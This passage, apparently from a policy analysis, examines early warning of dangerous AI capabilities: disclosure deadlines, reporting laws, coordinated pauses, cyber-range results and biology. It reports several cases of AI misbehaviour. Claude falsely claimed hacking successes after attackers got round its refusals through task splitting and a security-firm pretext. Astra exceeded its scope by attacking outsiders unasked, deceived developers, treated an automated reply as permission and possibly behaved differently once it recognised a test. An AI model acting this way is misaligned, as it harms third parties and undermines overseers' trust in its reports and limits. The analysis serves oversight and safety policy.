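In May Anthropic let partners share findings with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual responsible-disclosure rules. Banks with access had also begun passing findings to smaller banks without it. A coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues describe would have passed warnings on from the first day, because that would have been its job.

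Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens the company's deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90 days for all. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the limit is 7 days. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days.

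The new deadlines are shorter because a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days once many people have models that can find it. But volunteer maintainers have no more time to fix flaws than before, and if they miss the deadline, attackers learn of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by including suggested patches where it can and by agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. The shorter deadlines will probably work well for companies with security teams and less well for projects that were already behind.

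### The channels that exist now

Glasswing relied on one company's decision to share. Several laws and agreements now also direct developers to pass information on, though their triggers and deadlines differ.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies, to one another | Flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | Voluntary |
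| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers, to the same office | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use of models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
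| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that sign it, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice | The same companies, to the AI Office | A report on each model's risks and protections | Around the time of release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The European code has the most finely graded deadlines. A company has two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but it describes a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code.

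The short deadlines in these laws apply to incidents, which limits their use for early warning. Under SB 53, most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, though deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A test result showing that a model has become much better at hacking isn't an incident under any of these rules.

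OpenAI, for example, announced its alarm over Astra voluntarily. Otherwise, the finding would have been due in its next quarterly summary for California, up to three months later. At AISI's estimated rate, cyber time horizons grow by more than half in three months. Under the EU code, the AI Office would have received the information only around the time of Astra's release, when internal use was well under way.

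The Frontier Model Forum agreement does cover capabilities, so in principle it is the closest of these channels to the 2024 plan. But it only connects member companies, so other companies, governments and the owners of vulnerable systems aren't automatically told. O'Brien and colleagues recommended firm deadlines for reporting capabilities, citing American rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. A state could come close to their plan by adding to the existing laws a requirement that developers report within 72 hours whenever a model passes an alarm threshold in their own safety policies.

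That would still leave most countries without a channel. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Sharing risk information across borders was among the most evident gaps. This matters because a model released in one country can be used against another within hours.

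### What people can do with a warning

The possible responses differ in how soon they can begin and, more importantly, how long they take to reduce the danger. The times below are rough and come mainly from the 2026 cyber cases.

| Response | Time to begin | Time to take effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Hours | At once, for outside users | Internal use, theft, rival models |
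| Release to selected users | Days to weeks, for vetting | At once, for everyone else | Leaks through a user, unequal protection |
| Strengthen safeguards | Days | Weeks to months, with outside testing | Theft, rivals, open-weight copies |
| Prepare defences | Days to weeks | Two weeks for a typical serious flaw, months or years for a whole sector | Systems that nobody maintains |
| Pause development | Hours | At once, for that company's next model | Existing models, developers that carry on |

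A company can delay a release or pause development with a single decision, so it can do either even when the warning comes late. Both measures allow time to prepare safeguards and defences but don't remove the danger, so they are worth taking only if someone uses that time.

Anthropic first responded to Mythos Preview by restricting its release. In May it explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. By July it was offering the public a related model, Fable 5, with deliberately cautious cyber filters. Governments can also restrict access. Anthropic reported that a US export control directive had suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

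Defensive preparation is the only response on the list that still helps after the capability has spread, but it is also the slowest. It is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. In a second scenario, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a tool that designs viruses unlike any on the lists that DNA suppliers check, and suppose that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. A government laboratory first has to confirm the danger by experiment, and suppliers then need new screening methods. The 2025 laboratory trial on novices and viruses took eight months from start to publication, so confirmation alone could take most of that time.

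Modest first steps limit what is lost if an alarm is false, but defensive preparation is so slow that it has to begin before the evidence is complete. Some preparations, such as screening DNA orders or patching old software, are useful even if the alarm turns out to be false.

### Pausing together

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that companies coordinate their pauses to address this problem. O'Brien and colleagues also list pausing among the responses available to a developer.

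Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are notified and pause related work. The developers then study the capability and put safety measures in place, and they resume only when the measures meet agreed thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and pause when it finds a dangerous model, or follow a law that requires them to pause.

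A pause gives defenders more time when more of the leading companies join it. Suppose one company has a dangerous capability, a second will have it in 3 months and a third in 6. If only the first pauses, defenders get at most 3 months before a rival has it. If the first two pause, defenders get 6 months. If all three pause, defenders have until the next developer outside the agreement catches up. Coordinated pausing is therefore most useful when few companies are near the frontier and the rest are far behind. Open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, so a pause by every leading closed developer might give defenders about half a year.

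#### Antitrust

Competition law is the most concrete obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back new products looks much like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

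This uncertainty also affects the earlier steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that companies hesitate even to exchange test results because they fear losing secrets and don't know whether the exchange would break antitrust rules.

The antitrust risk depends on the form of the pause. A company that reads a public warning and decides on its own to pause has made no agreement. A law that orders a pause largely removes the problem. A shared auditor falls in between, because a court might treat several contracts with the same terms as one agreement among rivals. Companies could reduce the risk by limiting the pause to the specific danger, tying it to published tests, keeping prices and product plans out of the discussion, and asking the competition authorities for their view. They would have to settle all of this in advance, because none of it can be done in the week after an alarm.

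#### Objections from competition itself

A pause can also hurt the companies that keep to it. A member could use the time to prepare its next training run while its rivals comply, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. A company that is behind gains from any pause that holds back the leader, so it has a reason to call for one on weak evidence. Warning companies that a rival has reached a new capability also shows them that it is achievable, which may encourage some to hurry.

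Fairness is also a problem, because if one company's model fails a test, the others have to stop work even though their models may have passed. They would be more likely to accept this if the pause covered only models of similar or greater ability and ended on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed it. A fixed end date weakens the safeguard, but companies are unlikely to join a scheme that could stop their work indefinitely because of a competitor's test result.

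### Dismissed and inflated alarms

A warning can reach the right person and still fail because that person would rather not believe it. The company that receives the warning usually also pays for the response. A delay means lost revenue this quarter, whereas the harm it may prevent would fall mostly on people outside the company and might never happen.

Warnings are easier to dismiss when progress is gradual. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried that officials would respond only to sudden jumps, while small increases from one model to the next added up to a large risk. An alarm threshold fixed beforehand partly addresses this because it compares each model with a set level instead of with the one before it.

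A warning can also fail to prompt action when people disagree about its severity. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a dispute between a company and an evaluator it has hired. By default the company wins, because it controls the release. An employee who disagrees may have more protection than before, since SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. An outside evaluator who depends on the company for the next contract has less protection.

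Companies can also profit from an alarm, because saying that a model is too dangerous to release advertises its abilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic asked for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It has since published coded fingerprints of its findings, so anyone can later check that it didn't alter them.

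Some evidence points to exaggeration, though it may not be deliberate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity isn't a disinterested critic, because he works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger. Maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own software.

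Inflated alarms, like frequent false ones, make people more likely to dismiss real ones. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to be impartial and the government to have its own experts who can verify a company's claim. Verification protects the public from a company that plays down a danger, and it lets an honest company show that its alarm isn't an advertisement.

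## What has been detected in time

Testers have caught several dangerous capabilities before a model's public release, most clearly in cybersecurity. They have had less success in giving warning before an incident. Spies ran a largely automated hacking campaign with Claude months before OpenAI gave any model its "High" cyber rating, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face before the company warned about Astra. In biology, the warning came first, and no publicly confirmed attack has followed. In AI research, there is no agreement on which event a warning should precede.

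A true lead time is the time between a warning about a model and harm from that same model, but the public record rarely allows this to be measured. Every row below combines different models, usually from different companies, so the gaps show only whether testers and developers as a group were ahead of events.

| Hazard | First precursor result | Developer's decision | First known event | Time between | Whose models? |
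|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI for cyberattacks | 2025, not before April: a model completes an expert-level AISI task | February 2026: OpenAI first treats a model as High | September 2025: Anthropic detects a largely automated espionage campaign | Event at most 5 months after the precursor, and 5 months before the decision | Spies used Anthropic's model; OpenAI rated its own |
| Models attacking outsiders unasked | April 2026: Mythos Preview completes AISI's 32-step attack | 7 August 2026: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra; 1 September: Critical | January 2026: incident in an Anthropic test, discovered in August; July: Hugging Face break-in | First event 3 months before the precursor; July event 3 months after it and weeks before the alarm | Anthropic's and OpenAI's; Astra took no part in the break-in |
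| Open-weight models able to attack networks | April 2026: the same result | April 2026: Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected defenders | July 2026: Kimi K3 completes the same attack once (a capability, not a known harm) | About 3½ months | Anthropic's, then Moonshot's |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Early 2024: models outscore experts on AISI's biology questions | May and July 2025: Anthropic, then OpenAI, add protections as a precaution | No publicly confirmed attack | Over a year from precursor to decision | Several companies' |
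| AI research by AI | December 2025: AISI reports over 40% success on hour-long software tasks | November 2026: OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High | No agreed event | 11 months from precursor to decision | Several companies', then OpenAI's |

Anthropic learned of the January incident seven months late, so the dates in the fourth column may still move backwards.

### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

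AISI's simulated networks provide the best series of dated results. One version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April but failed to complete Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

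OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. It finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In results from May, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave its partners the newer version, so the April test had understated the capabilities of the model they received.

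With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

Neither range had defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with separate Windows account systems for office work, management and research. An attacking model starts connected to the network but without an account, and has to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the research system's administrator. AISI planted no route to that goal, and the NCSC found no complete route when reviewing the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

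The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. The prediction failed the first time AISI used the range:

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

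Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed Mythos Preview on the easier ranges in April.

GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July and GPT-6 Astra from September. On this range, models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in about two months, the kind of jump that is too fast for an early warning system to catch in time. Finer tests make the change look smaller. On ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. The firm found almost no change in the ability to evade detection, where Astra scored 52%.

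Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so the exercise didn't test evasion. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or slip past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He said defenders could detect such attacks, though this helps only if they react in time. The median run took 15 hours, so they would have less than a day to respond.

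AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, so testing ended at most a few days before the release. AISI published its findings on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so the findings confirmed a warning that the company had given in August.

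### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. To get around the model's refusals, the hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security firm. Claude also falsely reported successes, including login details that didn't work.

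Anthropic caught the campaign by monitoring its users, without any warning from a capability test. The autonomous tests available couldn't easily have given one. No model finished The Last Ones until about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign, because the range requires a model to do everything itself, whereas a human spy will do 10 or 20% of the work. Zero Energy has the same limitation. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A test of full autonomy will tend to give warning of this kind of misuse too late.

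The companies' thresholds were also poorly placed to give early warning. Anthropic's safety policy at the time listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no fixed threshold for them. OpenAI had a threshold but first treated a model as High in February 2026. ITPro reported that the company had earlier warned that its future models could pose a high cyber risk.

This is less of a failure than the dates suggest, because OpenAI's thresholds are about severe harm and a few break-ins fall well short of that. The campaign could even count as a precursor to larger attacks. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have since suffered AI-assisted attacks. Engadget reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for days after such an attack. Neither outlet names the models involved,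 so nobody can tell from these reports whether a test had given warning.

### Astra before and after the alarm

The Hugging Face break-in happened weeks before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not involved. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the weak point was the company's own testing, and a rating that triggers safeguards only at release would have come too late.

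OpenAI collected much stronger evidence between the alarm on 7 August and the Critical rating on 1 September. Besides escaping from a hardened browser, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

The warning also slowed the company's training. After the break-in, it paused certain frontier runs for two weeks and delayed larger ones for future versions of Astra until it had stricter requirements in place. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating.

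#### The supply-chain simulation

On 28 September, UK AISI published its simulation of whether Astra would attack outsiders without being told to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. With the cyber filters switched off, GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

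Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the rate could be lower where someone supervises the agent, though perhaps not where agents run unattended for hours.

The percentages also depend on both willingness and skill. A model that attempts a supply-chain attack and fails isn't counted as completing one, so Astra's greater ability may explain part of the difference between it and its predecessors. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognized that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

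On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date and far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. AISI tested Astra before release but published the result 25 days after release. It isn't clear when OpenAI learned of the result, which could have informed its safeguards if the company knew before release. Customers deciding how much freedom to give the model had no warning from the test until AISI published.

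Two real incidents had already shown the danger. In July, a Mythos 5 agent at AISI tried to get harmful code into a real public project. In the week before the simulation appeared, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide for building such tests, but that finding failures with no precedent remains "an urgent and open technical question".

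### How closed models give notice of open ones

When testing finds a capability in a closed model, defenders learn that current methods can produce it, which is the hardest thing to establish about a future open-weight model. They still do not know when an open-weight model will have it. If open-weight developers trail closed ones by a steady interval, defenders can estimate a rough deadline by adding that interval to the closed model's release date.

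In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. The midpoint, 5½ months, is down from 8 months in 2025. The gap is wider when models have to carry out whole attacks. On The Last Ones, one such test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder.

AISI had warned that the estimate might not hold for the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 was an early test. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, a gap of about five months. The gap was smaller when measured by first completion. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters by 27 July, 111 days later. One completion in ten attempts is weak evidence, so the five-month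 figure is probably the better guide.

Applied to Zero Energy, the estimate gives these dates:

| Starting point | 4 months later | 7 months later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026 | Early January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, released mid-November 2026 | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |

These dates are consistent with the NCSC's expectation that comparable open-weight models will arrive during 2027. On the dates in the first row, a defender who first heard of the danger on 1 December would have between one and four months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. The lag between closed and open models starts when the closed model is released, so slow publication leaves defenders less time.

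The deadline could come later, because the jump to Zero Energy may be harder to copy than earlier gains, or earlier, because the gap has been shrinking. A cautious defender would prepare for the early date and keep checking new open-weight models. Haigh similarly advises organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or before as out of date, and to patch within hours any systems that must stay exposed to the internet.

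### Biology and chemistry

Developers warned of dangerous capabilities earlier in biology than in cybersecurity, and on weaker evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

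Anthropic later gave a more definite answer in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It treated its lower threshold, for help with known weapons, as reached and its higher threshold, for novel weapons, as not reached. It also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. These are the developer's own conclusions from highly sensitive tests, and outsiders can't check them in detail.

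The British government's summary of the independent evidence makes a stronger claim than the trials behind it support. DSIT, the department that runs AISI, said in its December 2025 release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found that AI had no clear effect on whether they completed the whole workflow, though AISI found large gains in writing protocols.

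One measurable benefit of the ratings is that companies improved their safeguards. AISI's attackers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly 40 times as long. Every system they tested still had some weakness.

Biological attacks are so rare that the absence of a known one is weak evidence of whether the warning was useful or needless. Even if AI without any safeguards would lead to one attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 17 months after OpenAI's first High rating would be about 87%.

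AISI's estimate of the open-weight delay covers only cyber tasks, so defenders have no comparable estimate for biology. In October 2026, AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from training data makes open-weight protein models safer. It found that this is effective, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. AISI also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool will give defenders less time than its developers expect.

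### Is "cannot rule out" a success?

Companies have raised their most important alarms when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. In doing so, they admitted that their tests are too imprecise to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Early warning also worked as intended, because this imprecision led them to act before they had proof.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol can serve as an illustration. Under its usual scoring rule, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Suppose that this uncertainty is typical, that time horizons double every four months, and that danger begins at some known time horizon. The rule for raising the alarm then decides when it comes:

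| Rule | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|
| Danger can't be ruled out (top of the interval reaches the danger level) | About 7 months before the best estimate reaches it |
| Danger is more likely than not | When the best estimate reaches it |
| Danger is proven (bottom of the interval reaches the danger level) | About 5 months after |

The first and last rules are three doublings apart, or a year. Two companies with identical models and tests could therefore raise the alarm a year apart because one requires proof of danger and the other requires proof of safety. A better test would narrow the interval, so the precautionary company would raise its alarm later.

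To get the extra notice, the company restricts models that may be harmless. OpenAI expects the safeguards on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work and sometimes work unrelated to security. That seems acceptable if the doubt about whether a model is dangerous lasts for weeks, but it becomes harder to justify if the doubt is never resolved.

By this standard, raising the Astra alarm was a successful decision. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, confirmed the danger 25 days later with specific exploits, and was 116 days ahead of AISI's published results on Zero Energy. It also had a test that could settle the question, because a working exploit is hard to dispute.

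Biology has no such test that is safe to run. OpenAI's rating began as a precaution, and the uplift trials published since have not settled whether it was needed. A precautionary rating that stays in place for years still protects the public if the safeguards are good, but it stops working as a warning. If every new model is rated High because nobody can show otherwise, officials and DNA suppliers can't learn how much the danger has grown from the next High rating.

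### AI research by AI

The hazard here is that AI speeds up its own development until people can no longer follow or control it. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies doing the research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

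OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. Its 2025 framework defined that level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

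These measures describe how much work AI does, which can differ greatly from how much it speeds up research. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, the team works 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6), because people still have to do everything else. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is also hard to interpret, because whether Claude "leads" a piece of work is close to a yes-or-no judgement. Gradual improvement could therefore look sudden, as it can with all-or-nothing test scores.

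Outsiders have no continuous series of measurements for checking these claims. AISI found that by late 2025 models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier, but success on such short tasks is little evidence of how models would do on research that takes weeks. METR's series came closest until models became too capable for its tasks to measure. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tried a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. This casts doubt on broad claims of automated research, though two papers are far too few to show a trend.

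A useful series would repeat such a test on each new model, with fresh unpublished questions and judges from outside the companies. It would also have to include models in internal use, because a developer can speed up its research with a model it never releases.
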